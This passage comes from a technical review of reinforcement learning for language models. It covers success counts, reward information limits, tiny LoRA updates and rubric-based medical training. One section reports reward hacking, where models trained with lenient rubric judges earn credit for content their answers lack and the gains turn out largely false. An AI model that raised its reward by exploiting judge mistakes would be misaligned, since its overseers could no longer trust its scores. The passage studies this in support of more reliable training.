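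| Training problems | Groups that could contain a success | Runs that learned |
|---|---|---|
| 400, each shown once | about 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 1,600, each shown once | about 40 | 6 of 10 |
| 400, each shown eight times | about 80 | 10 of 10 |

A repeated problem therefore counts as a new group. Extra training steps alone don't explain the improvement, because spreading the 1,600 problems over four times as many steps made no difference.

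The researchers also retrained on the switch that appeared once in 232 decisions, which no run had learned, using four to eight times the original budget. This time 15 of 20 runs learned it, close to the 15.1 predicted from the count. Someone who saw only the first runs could easily have concluded that reinforcement learning could not teach this behaviour. For a switch ten times rarer, the formula gives a run a 50% chance of learning it at about 40 times the original budget.

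The count can underestimate the chance that training will succeed when problems repeat, because it uses the success rate from before training, and practice raises that rate. With the number of groups held constant, 6 of 10 runs learned when each problem appeared once, and all 10 did when each appeared 64 times. Restarting from the base model loses this progress. A single long run succeeded for 9 of 10 random seeds, but when the same budget was split into eight restarts, only 3 of 10 seeds had any successful run.

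Changing the training method moved the thresholds. Lower learning rates or a simpler optimiser required two to three times as many successful groups. Dividing advantages by the standard deviation, as the original GRPO does, required about one and a half times as many, which would put even odds at roughly 50 groups. Under all twelve changes, the number of successful groups still predicted the outcome better than the number of successful attempts or distinct problems did.

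### Applying the count to larger models

The formula works for a model of any size, but the thresholds of 10, 35 and 80 come from models with at most 85 million parameters, pass/fail rewards and a single simple skill. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues wanted to repeat the experiment with OLMo-3-7B, which is about 80 times larger. That model won only 60% of ordinary games, mostly because it wrote invalid actions, so they could not train it on the task. A developer can use the count of successful groups to compare planned runs, but shouldn't treat 35 as a target for a large model.

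The calculation also needs a success rate for each problem, because an average can mislead. Suppose a model succeeds on 0.1% of attempts across 10,000 problems, with one group of 8 attempts per problem. If every problem is equally hard, the expected number of groups with at least one success is about 80. If the model instead solves 1% of the problems 10% of the time and never solves the rest, that number falls to about 57. If it always solves ten problems and never solves the others, only 10 groups contain a success, and they produce no update because all 8 attempts in each group succeed.

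Real models show the same unevenness. *How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) recorded the rewards in groups of four attempts at mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct succeeded in 66% of its attempts. If all problems had been equally hard, all four rewards would have matched in 20% of groups. They matched in 73%, so only about a quarter of the groups could produce an update.

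Estimating a low success rate takes many samples. Even 128 failures in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to 2.3%. In a planned run of 10,000 groups of 8 attempts, the expected number of groups with at least one success could therefore be anything from 0 to about 1,700. Pooling samples from many problems that need the same skill is more practical. A test of 10,000 answers should contain about 10 successes if the average rate is 0.001 and about 1 if it is 0.0001, and it needs only an eighth as many answers as the planned run.

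Researchers also have to decide which problems share a skill, which is probably the hardest part. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 60 hard physics problems. The base model had succeeded often enough for training to raise its success rate on those problems from 10% to 28%, but it did not improve on 293 other hard problems or on the held-out test. In training on factual questions, by contrast, the hardest questions produced most of the gain on other questions.

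The physics runs lasted at most sixty updates, so longer training might have had broader effects. But physics problems may have less in common with each other than chests and ice walls in a puzzle game do. If 80 successful groups cover 80 unrelated skills, there is only one successful group for each skill.

Even a good estimate of the starting rates doesn't fully predict the result of training. In *RL Starts before RL* (2026), two starting models reached different final scores even though they produced mixed groups, containing both correct and incorrect answers, at nearly the same rate (53.5% and 54.4% for groups of eight).

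### How much information a score carries

A success helps the model learn a fact only if the score carries information about that fact. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A pass/fail score therefore carries at most one bit per attempt on average. It carries less when one result is more likely than the other, for example 0.08 bits when the model succeeds 1% of the time.

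Picking one fact out of 1,000 takes about ten bits of information, or ten yes-or-no questions that each halve the list of possibilities. A model in training can't halve the list this way, because it only finds out whether the answer it gave was right. If it guesses evenly among 1,000 answers, it needs about 1,000 attempts on average to find the right one. If it can already narrow the list to four, it needs about four. Reward is therefore much better at completing partial knowledge than at supplying a fact from nothing.

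*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives a more general argument. In methods such as GRPO, each update multiplies a direction, which makes the model's own answer more likely, by the advantage, a number that sets the size of the step and whether it goes towards or away from that answer. The direction depends only on the model and the text it wrote, so all information about which answers earn reward must come through the advantage. An advantage that can take B different values carries at most log2(B) bits, and it carries none if no attempt ever earns a reward.

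In one Thinking Machines experiment, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems. At one bit per attempt, the run could supply at most about 320,000 bits of information, or 40 kilobytes. According to the company, ordinary training text carries around one bit per token, so a few novels could supply as much.

This limit applies to information about the right answers. The model can still change by more than that, because training also reinforces text the model wrote itself. This is how the models Atmakuru and Goyal tested came to retain their own false statements. Thinking Machines also point out that the limit may hold only for this family of algorithms, since other kinds of reinforcement learning might extract more information from each attempt.

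The limit doesn't rule out teaching facts through reward either. In theory, 320,000 bits could pick out 32,000 facts, each from a list of a thousand candidates. A real run would teach far fewer, because the model would have to guess each fact before it could be rewarded for it.

### Adding ten criteria into one score

A rubric has more possible scores than a pass/fail check, but adding up the marks discards much of the judge's assessment. If a rubric has ten criteria, each marked 0 or 1, the separate marks can carry up to ten bits. Their total has only 11 possible values, so it carries at most log2(11), or about 3.5 bits.

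The realistic figure is lower because middle scores are the most common. If an answer meets each criterion half the time, independently of the others, the total score carries about 2.7 bits of information. An answer can score 5 out of 10 in 252 ways. One with the right drug and the wrong dose can score the same as one with the wrong drug and the right dose, and GRPO will treat them identically.

Unequal weights can preserve more of the detail. With weights of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, every combination of marks would have its own total, so the score could carry all ten bits. But this would help the model very little, because GRPO doesn't separate a total into the criteria that produced it. Such weights would also make one criterion worth more than the other nine combined.

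Criteria that the model fails on every attempt, like the dose in the sodium bicarbonate example, further lower the limit on how much information the total score can carry. If the model always fails six of ten equally weighted criteria, the total can take only five values and carries at most 2.3 bits.

One alternative is to give the model written feedback. In *LLM-as-a-Coach* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a feedback model read each answer with its rubric and wrote general advice for similar tasks. A copy of the model being trained read this advice, and training moved the original towards the copy's word choices. Ye and colleagues calculate that 1,024 tokens of advice could carry up to 17,600 bits, compared with 3.3 bits for a score from 1 to 10. They caution that this is a theoretical capacity and that the amount of useful information may be much smaller.

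Their results support that caution. The table compares the two methods for Qwen3-8B, with feedback from either Qwen3-8B itself or OpenAI's GPT-4o. The first results column covers held-out user requests, and the other two are public tests of open-ended answers.

| Feedback | User requests | AlpacaEval | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from Qwen3-8B | 79.2 | 37.3 | 18.4 |
| Advice from Qwen3-8B | 80.0 | 40.0 | 21.8 |
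| Score from GPT-4o | 80.4 | 38.2 | 19.2 |
| Advice from GPT-4o | 80.7 | 37.4 | 22.0 |

Advice usually worked better, but the gains were at most 3.4 points here, and one score fell, even though advice had more than 5,000 times the capacity. When Qwen3-8B wrote its own advice, the only outside knowledge was in the rubrics, which GPT-4o had written, so a long message couldn't add expertise that both Qwen3-8B and the rubrics lacked.

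### Training with very few parameters

If reinforcement learning supplies so little information, a model should need only a small change to its weights to absorb it. Researchers can test this with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on whose size depends on its rank. Thinking Machines trained Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of mathematics problems and found that training the smallest standard add-on, with rank 1 and about 3 million parameters, worked as well as training all 8 billion.

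The model could still have learned something new despite that result, because 3 million parameters can store a lot of information. Thinking Machines cite an estimate from earlier work of two bits per parameter, which would give 6 million bits. That would be enough to store about 600,000 facts, if each fact were one of a thousand possibilities.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues provide much stronger evidence in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026). Their add-on combines fixed random matrices with the main directions of the model's own weight matrices, and they train only the few numbers that set the mixture. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the school arithmetic test GSM8K and compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions.

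| Trained parameters | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

The 13 parameters take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, enough to pick about 20 facts, each from a list of a thousand. The 15-point gain corresponds to roughly 200 of the 1,319 test problems, and the update is far too small to contain solutions to all of these. The model must therefore have relied almost entirely on what its weights already held. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already have had the knowledge and only needed to change its style, for example by writing longer answers.

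Supervised fine-tuning probably did worse because it trains the model to reproduce every word of a solution, including details that don't affect whether the answer is right. That is too much information to fit with so few parameters, and a reward contains much less.

Some of the 15-point gain may have come from training the model to present its answers in the expected way, rather than from better arithmetic, even though only 13 parameters were trained. Morris and colleagues also list another team's score of 88.2% for the untrained model on the same test, which is 12 points higher than their own measurement. Differences in prompts or answer checking could explain the gap.

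The result also depends heavily on the model. Kulkarni and colleagues tried a similar method on several model families. With four or fewer trained parameters, the scores of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B changed by at most 1.9 points on either main test. A much larger add-on, with rank 32, raised the GSM8K scores of Llama and Mistral by about 19 points.

This doesn't mean that Llama and Mistral had to learn new facts. A tiny add-on can change the weights in only a few randomly chosen directions, and Kulkarni and colleagues think the useful direction for these models lay elsewhere. An add-on's design can matter as much as its size. Kazakov's *Structure Over Scale* (2026) found that ordinary LoRA suddenly failed as its rank increased. Two other designs stayed stable and were competitive with full training while changing less than 0.6% of the parameters. So success with very few parameters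 is good evidence that a model already had the knowledge, but failure is poor evidence that the knowledge was missing.

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) supports the view that reinforcement learning for mathematics mostly uses what the model learned in pretraining. The study trained small add-ons to imitate models that had already undergone reinforcement learning. The add-ons had less than 0.5% of the parameters and were trained on only 100 problems, too few to convey much factual knowledge, but they matched those models on two mathematics tests.

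In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) studied attention heads, the components that pass information between words, in small models. GRPO activated relatively few new heads, while supervised fine-tuning added many that stayed active. They conclude from this that GRPO mainly optimises existing pathways. This is weaker evidence, because changes to a few heads could still have a large effect.

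Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics, where a model can often solve a new problem using general methods. Researchers could run the same experiment on facts by training 13 parameters on one set of factual questions and testing the model on unrelated facts. Since the update could hold at most about 20 facts, a large gain would have to come from facts the model already knew.

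## What rubric training changes in a model

Most of the evidence that reinforcement learning narrows a model comes from verifiable rewards, chiefly in mathematics and code. Direct tests under rubric rewards are fewer and harder to run, because an answer can meet some criteria and miss others, so there is no single success to count. Zhou and colleagues found that when they trained a model on rubric scores alone, its answers to the same question grew more alike in meaning as training went on. That may be harmless, since the answers could be converging on good advice.

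A more practical way to separate habits from knowledge is to compare the model's gain on rubric-graded conversations with its gain on an exam with fixed answers. However, the exam may not cover facts the model learned from the rubrics, such as how often to schedule a check-up.

### Rubric scores and exam scores

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,500 HealthBench conversations, using the physicians' criteria, and tested it on the other 500. They repeated the training with half of the criteria deleted, and again with the sign of every weight reversed, so that the model was rewarded for what the physicians had marked as bad. MedMCQA, in the last column, consists of questions from Indian medical entrance exams.

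| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 23.4 | 61.8 | 56.3 |
| Original | 52.0 | 62.3 | 56.3 |
| Half of the criteria deleted | 43.2 | 61.9 | 56.2 |
| Signs reversed | 4.3 | 61.2 | 55.8 |

Training with the original rubrics raised the MedQA score by only half a point, or about 6 of the exam's 1,273 questions. The reversed rubrics are more informative because the best and worst models differ by nearly 48 points on HealthBench but by about one point on MedQA. The model trained on the reversed rubrics still had its medical knowledge, so the training must have taught it to withhold or misuse that knowledge. The original rubrics probably changed the same habits in the opposite direction.

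After training on scores alone, the purely pretrained Qwen2.5-7B lost seven points on MedQA and five on MedMCQA. When the team trained the same model on the same conversations but let it read some of the criteria, its MedQA score ended three points higher than it started, at 58.2. The model trained on scores alone had therefore probably become worse at choosing an option rather than forgotten that much medicine, perhaps because it had learned to give long advice whatever the question.

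### When exam scores rise too

Hou and colleagues found larger exam gains from training on rubric scores alone. They trained separate Qwen3 models on health and science questions from RubricHub, a large collection with automatically generated rubrics. They tested the health models on MedQA and the science models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

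| Model | MedQA | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64.8 → 68.4 | 42.3 → 47.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 73.5 → 78.2 | 52.6 → 56.0 |

The MedQA gains amount to about 46 and 60 questions, which is hard to attribute to chance. The GPQA gains are much less certain because they amount to about 11 and 7 questions, and repeated tests of the same model had standard deviations of one to two points. All of these figures come from single training runs.

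Several differences could explain why exam scores rose here and not in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues. One is how often the training data was repeated. Zhou's team went through the same 4,500 conversations five times, while Hou's had nearly 30,000 health questions, more than the model could get through once in 300 steps. The amount of training probably doesn't explain the result, since both teams trained for roughly 300 to 350 steps.

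The kind of question probably matters more. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) also used RubricHub, and its medical questions came from a collection built for medical reasoning. Such questions often have a definite answer, in which case a criterion such as "states the correct diagnosis" is in effect a verifiable reward. HealthBench criteria more often reward asking for missing details, expressing uncertainty or sending someone to a doctor, none of which helps in an exam.

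Gunjal and colleagues also saw gains on GPQA-Diamond after training on about 20,000 science questions, many of which had definite answers. The first criterion in their example rubric is that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. Their best rubric method did up to 7% better, in relative terms, than training on a judge's overall rating. At an accuracy of around one third, that would be a little over two percentage points.

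The starting models also differ. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B can reason at length before answering, but Hou and colleagues ran them with this mode turned off. Training may have led the models to do some of that reasoning in their answers. In the experiment by Ma and Hewitt, reasoning alone raised scores on factual questions by about 15 points, so restoring even some of it could produce gains of this size.

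Another comparison suggests that the model had the knowledge before rubric training. Alibaba later released a version of Qwen3-4B tuned to answer directly, and Zhou and colleagues measured its MedQA score at 72.9 before any rubric training. Hou's trained model reached 68.4. If both versions share the same pretraining, the trained model fell short of what that pretraining could support. However, the later tuning may have added some knowledge, and the two teams ran the exam separately. Testing the original Qwen3-4B with its reasoning mode on would be a cleaner check. If it already scores 68 or more, Hou's model could have reached its score without learning any medicine from the rubrics.

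### Letting the model read the rubric

The model can also read the rubric during training. Zhou and colleagues' method, RuscaRL, has the model write eight answers to each question, with a different number of criteria in the prompt each time. For the sodium bicarbonate rubric, which has seven criteria, the first prompt would include all seven, the second a random six, and so on down to the eighth, which would include only the question. The judge scores every answer against the full rubric.

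The update then makes the better answers more likely in response to the question alone, without the criteria. About a fifth of the way through training, the number of criteria shown drops quickly to zero, and the rest of the run uses ordinary prompts.

RISE-RL, the method that Hou and colleagues propose, shows the criteria more selectively. The model first writes eight answers without help. For each criterion, the program multiplies the weight by the number of answers that missed it:

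priority = weight × number of answers that missed the criterion

In the earlier table for the sodium bicarbonate question, all four attempts missed the recommended dose, a criterion with a weight of 5, so its priority is 20. Only one attempt missed the dose formula, so its priority is 5. The program adds the highest-priority criteria, up to five, to the prompt, and the model writes eight more answers.

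RISE-RL keeps the new answers that score above the average of the unaided ones and trains the model to reproduce them from the question alone. It puts more weight on words that the model was unlikely to write without help. A word with a probability of 1% gets about nine times the weight of a word with a probability of 90%. In the larger model's health run, this phase lasted 60 steps, and ordinary rubric training followed.

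Both methods can train the rubric writers' knowledge into the model's weights. Suppose the model recommends 150 mEq in one of 1,000 unaided attempts. With groups of eight attempts, a score could reward that dose about once every 125 groups on average. In early training, RuscaRL would include the dose in the prompt for about four of the eight attempts in each group, so the model could copy it. The update then makes "150 mEq" more likely when the model sees only the question. A criterion can give the model the fact itself, while a score provides at most a few bits of information about an answer the model has already written.

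This is much closer to supervised fine-tuning than to learning from reward, so it probably has the same weakness. In the experiments on factual questions, fine-tuning mostly taught models the facts in the training set and did little for others, so an exam on other facts would show little of what a model had learned. Researchers could test whether the model learned what the rubric writers knew by turning facts from the training rubrics into short questions and asking them before and after training, but neither team did this.

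### Results with the rubric in the prompt

The two teams disagree about how well RuscaRL works. The table shows HealthBench scores, which Zhou and colleagues measured on 500 conversations and Hou and colleagues on the full set.

| Team and model | Before training | Rubric scores only | RuscaRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 23.4 | 52.0 | 56.4 |
| Zhou, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 40.2 | 49.6 | 56.5 |
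| Hou, Qwen3-4B | 37.4 | 52.0 | 43.5 |
| Hou, Qwen3-14B | 43.9 | 57.9 | 50.9 |

In the rerun by Hou's team, RuscaRL did seven to eight points worse than training on scores alone. It also lowered the GPQA score of the 14-billion-parameter model from 52.6 to 46.1. In the training curves for writing and chat, the reward collapses after about 100 of 500 steps, when the criteria disappear from the prompts, and never returns to its earlier level. This suggests that the model had learned to follow criteria in its prompt but not to answer well without them.

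The method is sensitive to details that could account for much of the disagreement. When Zhou and colleagues calculated the update with the criteria still in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 45.7 on HealthBench, nearly 11 points below the standard version. With the full rubric in the prompt for the whole run, it reached 36.8. Zhou's team also adjusted the withdrawal point for some models, while Hou's used one setting throughout. Teams usually tune their own method more carefully than a rival's, so the method's actual effect may be between the two results.

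Even in the more favourable experiments, reading the criteria added little on exams. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 63.5 on MedQA when it had read the criteria during training, compared with 62.3 when it was trained on rubric scores alone. Its largest gains were again in how it answered. RuscaRL training on medical conversations alone raised its score on WritingBench, a test of general writing, from 45.2 to 55.8, nearly as much as training on writing tasks, which raised it to 56.1.

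RISE-RL's 14-billion-parameter model scored 81.6 on the MedQA exam, compared with 78.2 for the version trained on scores alone. The smaller model scored one point higher than its counterpart. Hou and colleagues also varied how long they gave the larger model the criteria. All five runs scored between 80.2 and 81.6, so the gain doesn't seem to depend on one lucky run. It could come from better reasoning or from medical facts in the rubrics, and the exam score doesn't distinguish between these.

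Hou's team examined how rubric training changes a model's performance on individual criteria. They took 16 health questions with 391 criteria in total and sampled eight answers to each question from Qwen3-4B before training. The model met 230 of the criteria in at most two of the eight answers. After 300 steps of training on scores alone, it met these difficult criteria 25.9% of the time, compared with 33.1% with RISE-RL. After training on scores alone, it met the criteria that had already been easy for it 82.5% of the time, so there is no sign that it lost much on those.

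One question came from a woman who was 35 weeks and 4 days pregnant and wanted to drive to Lake Tahoe. Before training, the model's answers never combined advice to consult her obstetrician with a disclaimer that they didn't replace personal medical advice. After 300 steps, three of eight answers did so with training on scores alone, and all eight did with RISE-RL. No answer before training mentioned that labour can start this early, but four did after training on scores alone and five after RISE-RL. Adding a disclaimer is plainly a habit, and the model almost certainly already knew that babies can arrive early, so training must have made it more likely to mention this.

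### The best of 2,048 answers

For rubric rewards, the closest equivalent to pass@k is best-of-N, the highest rubric score among N answers to the same question. Zhou and colleagues sampled 2,048 answers per question and found that the best answers from the model trained with RuscaRL scored higher than the best from the model before reinforcement learning or from one trained on scores alone. They conclude that reading the rubric expands what the model can do.

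The conclusion may be right, but this measurement only weakly supports it. To save money, the team graded these answers with Qwen3-32B, which had also supplied the reward in training, so the model had already learned to write answers that this judge scores highly. Taking the best of many answers also favours grading mistakes. If a judge wrongly credits a missing criterion 5% of the time, then among 2,048 answers that each miss two criteria, about 5 will get credit for both.

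The team also checked whether the untrained model would rarely have written the new answers. For each of the 500 test conversations, they took the trained model's answer and compared the average probability of its tokens under the model before and after training. This average more than doubled for 321 answers with RuscaRL and for 45 with training on scores alone. RuscaRL therefore changed the wording far more, but new wording does not necessarily contain new facts.

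In the most extreme case, the average token in an answer became about 2.6 million times more likely after training, so the untrained model had given it a probability below one in 2.6 million. Language models don't assign such low probabilities to ordinary medical prose, so odd characters or formatting seem a more likely explanation than new medical knowledge.

### Giving the judge more to read

Developers can also give the judge information that the model doesn't see. Gunjal and colleagues compared several ways of doing this by training Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and testing it on 1,000 others.

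| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4 |
| Judge's overall rating | 23.9 |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8 |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9 |

Giving the judge a reference answer raised the result by nearly eight points, although the model being trained was not given that answer. The reference made the judge better at picking the best of the 16 answers in each group, but it couldn't teach the model a fact that was missing from all 16.

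Fine-tuning was the only method in the table that trained the model on the experts' own words, and it gave the lowest score. This suggests that HealthBench largely rewards covering many points, which the model practises directly in rubric training, rather than mainly measuring medical knowledge. In a related experiment, training on only the essential criteria gave a score of 34.9, compared with 37.2 for the full list.

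The same limit would apply if the judge could see passages from medical guidelines or journals that the policy couldn't. The judge could check claims more reliably and reward correct ones it might otherwise have missed, but only after the policy had made them.

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) trained models on PubMedQA, where each question asks what a medical study found and the answer is yes, no or maybe. Ordinary rubric training raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B from 52.6% to 72.4%. But the prompt includes the study's abstract, so the model can look up the finding, and the benchmark tests reading rather than recall. Testing recall would require hiding the abstract from the policy but not from the judge, and measuring the gain on studies outside the training set.

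### Credit for missing content

A rubric score can rise without the answers improving, because training reinforces answers that the judge mistakenly scores too highly. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

Fan and Yoon describe a patient who asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent, and whether this varies by region. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only mentions that guidelines differ by region, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

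One test of how often this happens used 1,000 answers that a judge had credited during training. GPT-5.5 made two edited versions of each answer, one without anything that could satisfy the criterion and one without the general remarks. The judges then graded the edited answers.

| Judge | Awards kept without the required content | Awards kept without general remarks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
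| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

GPT-4o-mini withdrew 18% of its awards when the edits removed the required content and 7% when they removed nothing that mattered, a difference of only about 11 points. These figures may overstate how easily the judges are fooled, because some of the original answers probably lacked the required content to begin with, and the edits may have left traces of it in others. Even so, both judges often gave credit for covering the general topic.

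Such mistakes can reverse the direction of training. Suppose one answer in a group of four scores 0.5, including 0.3 for something it doesn't contain, and the other three score 0.4. The mean is 0.425, so the first answer has an advantage of +0.075 and becomes more likely. Without the false credit it would score 0.2, the mean would be 0.35, and its advantage would be −0.15.

When Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench with either of these judges, the training reward rose while scores from a panel of three stronger models fell.

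Mahmoud and colleagues measured how this develops over a training run. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they calculated the share of criteria the judge had begun to credit that all three leading models on a panel rejected.

| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
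| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21% | 19–28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weaker judge, about two thirds of the apparent new progress was false. The real share may be higher, because the count includes only criteria that the whole panel rejected. The false share rose in the same way in larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

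These judges were wrong less often on answers the model gave before training. On those answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and gave undeserved credit on about 10%. Training then pushed the model toward the kinds of answer that GPT-4o-mini misjudged.

The team sorted 53,447 false credits by cause. In 36% of cases, the criterion asked for several things and the judge gave credit for only some of them. In 35%, the judge assumed something that the answer didn't state. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or just the right topic. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many of these errors, but in nearly the same proportions.

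Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge both in training and on HealthBench, so some of their reported gains may reflect the judge's mistakes rather than better answers. Their GPQA results don't have this problem, because the questions have fixed answers. Zhou and colleagues reduced this risk by training with one judge and testing with another, GPT-4.1. But if different judges tend to make the same kinds of mistake, this removes only part of the error.

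MetaRubric is meant to prevent false credit. The judge gives three scores for each criterion, based on whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it, and only the lowest score counts. The system also rewrites vague criteria during training, and a small model tries to answer factual questions using only the trained model's response.

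That last check also helps measure what ordinary rubric training does. Fan and Yoon used only questions that the small model couldn't answer without help. On the hard part of HealthBench, the small model answered 29.5% of them correctly when given the untrained Qwen3-4B's responses, and 31.1% when given its responses after ordinary rubric training. So the trained model's responses contained hardly any more of the facts that the questions asked about. The figure rose to 34.9% with MetaRubric, but some of that rise is expected because MetaRubric rewards success on questions of this kind. Fan and Yoon ran each version only once.

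### What a better judge leaves unsolved

A more accurate judge doesn't help with faults the rubric doesn't cover. Mahmoud and colleagues asked strong models to compare a model's answers from before and after it was trained with the better judge. The strong models preferred the later answers when they used the rubric, but the earlier ones when they judged the answers as a whole. The later answers included more points but were less accurate, relevant and concise.

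This decline can happen without any loss of knowledge. Many criteria reward an answer for mentioning something, and few penalise it for making unnecessary claims. If 90% of a model's claims are correct, an answer with 10 claims contains one error on average, and an answer with 20 contains two. The team found that the trained model's gains correlated with longer answers and more claims, but this doesn't prove that these caused the decline.

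The same researchers also tried to detect real progress without a panel of judges. They had the model being trained write ten answers to each of 300 questions while it could see the question's rubric. They then compared how likely the model was to write those answers with the rubric and without it. The closer the two probabilities, the more the model's ordinary answers resemble those it writes with the rubric in view.

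This measure followed the panel's scores closely in all four runs, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. The two also levelled off or fell together when the judge was weak, even as the reward from that judge kept climbing, so the correlation does not come only from both rising during training. The genuine improvement therefore seems to consist largely of the model doing unprompted what it could do when shown the rubric. For criteria such as "ask about other symptoms", this is clearly elicitation, since the model only needed a reminder. But when a criterion states a dose, the model may be copying the number from the rubric, which it could not do from a score alone.

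## Whether pretraining or the rubric's authors set the limit

If a model trains on scores alone and never reads the rubric, there is a simple argument that the rubric's authors don't limit what it can know:

1. Training reinforces only answers that the model itself wrote.
2. The rubric only scores those answers.
3. The content of the answers therefore comes from the model.
4. So the limit is what the model stored in pretraining, and the authors' own knowledge doesn't matter.

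"Pretraining" here includes any earlier training that added facts, since many base models have also gone through instruction tuning or distillation.

### How far each step holds

Step 1 describes the algorithm correctly, but a trained model can still combine familiar material in ways it never tried during training, as it did in the puzzle games. Combining material rarely helps with an isolated fact such as a dose, which a model usually can't work out from other facts.

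Step 2 is also correct, but a score helps only if it differs between answers in a group. *RuACT* (2026), from Zhejiang University and Huawei, measured how often this happens while training Qwen3-4B on medical questions. In 25% of 122,768 cases, all eight answers failed the criterion, and in 36% all eight met it. The criterion could favour one answer over another only in the remaining 39%.

The model could still meet many of the criteria that all eight of its answers had failed. Of 931 such criteria tracked on training questions, it met 35% in at least one of eight new answers after 200 steps of ordinary GRPO. In a separate test, the untrained model met only 21% of such criteria with 64 new answers. Training on scores alone can therefore make rare content much more common.

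Step 3 is the weakest. The model writes every statement, but the scores affect which statements it keeps making, and so convey some of the rubric authors' knowledge. Suppose a drug has 1,000 possible doses, and training raises the model's rate of giving the right one from 10% to nearly 100%. Picking one dose out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information. The table shows how much of that the model already had and how much the scores had to add.

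| Right dose before training | Bits from the model | Bits from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (an even guess) | 0 | 10.0 |
| 10% | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 9.8 | 0.2 |

The rubric's authors contribute almost nothing if the model already usually gives the right dose, and everything if it was guessing evenly. Step 4 should therefore state that pretraining limits which facts the model states often enough for training to reward, and that the rubric's authors influence which of those facts it keeps.

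### A drug interaction in four cases

Suppose a patient who takes simvastatin for high cholesterol asks a model about taking the antibiotic clarithromycin. Patients shouldn't take the two together, because clarithromycin slows the breakdown of simvastatin, which can cause serious muscle damage. The model may or may not know this, and the rubric may or may not include it.

| | Rubric includes the interaction | Rubric leaves it out |
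|---|---|---|
| Model knows it | Training makes the warning more common | No direct effect, though other training may change how often the model gives the warning |
| Model doesn't know it | No effect, unless the model guesses or the judge makes a mistake | No effect on this fact, and invented interactions may go unpunished |

If the model knows the interaction and sometimes mentions it, and the rubric includes it, training works as intended. If 2 of 8 answers give the warning, the criterion is worth 5 of 16 points, and the answers are otherwise equally good, those two answers each get an advantage of +0.23 and the other six each get −0.08. But if the model knows the interaction and never mentions it, all eight answers fail the criterion, and training on this question teaches it nothing about the warning.

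If the model hasn't learned the interaction, it might still earn the credit by warning about every antibiotic. Training would then reinforce a general habit of warning, and the model might warn patients about antibiotics that are safe with simvastatin. A rubric that also penalised false warnings would make this less likely.

If the rubric leaves out a drug interaction that the model learned in pretraining, how often the model warns about it depends on the rest of the training. The warning may become more common if other rubrics reward mentioning drug interactions, or rarer if the model fills its answers with points that do earn credit.

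The rubric's authors decide which facts to reward, but the model's earlier training mostly determines which of those facts it knows. An expert can get the model to use a fact it already knows by adding a criterion for it. If the model doesn't know the fact, the criterion can help only when the model happens to guess it.

### When every answer meets every criterion

Once all the answers in a group meet every criterion, their scores tie and the model learns nothing more from that question. The limit then seems to be the standard that the rubric's authors set.

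Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, examined 32,653 groups of answers from a training run with Qwen3-8B. In 24.5% of the groups, every answer received the same score. That score was at least 0.8 out of 1 in 95.5% of these tied groups, and 0.2 or less in only 2.2%.

These figures don't show that the model had reached an expert standard. Qwen3-8B wrote the rubrics itself, and a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, judged the answers. In 75% of groups, tied or not, every answer scored at least 0.8, so the criteria may have been easy or the judge lenient.

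Answers with the same mark can still differ in quality. In one *RuACT* experiment, an independent judge gave finer scores on criteria that all eight answers had met, and those scores varied in 71% of cases. The researchers then had a model split such criteria into more detailed ones. This raised the agreement between the rankings from the reward and from an independent judge from 57.7% to 60.8%, where 50% is chance. The gain is small, and all eight answers still got the same mark on 64% of the detailed criteria.

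Another option is to revise the rubric during training. *RARE* (2026) tested this on models that write scripts, continuing training from the same checkpoints with either the original rubric or a revised one. Models trained with the revised rubric scored 0.12 points higher after 5 steps and 0.79 points higher after 20.

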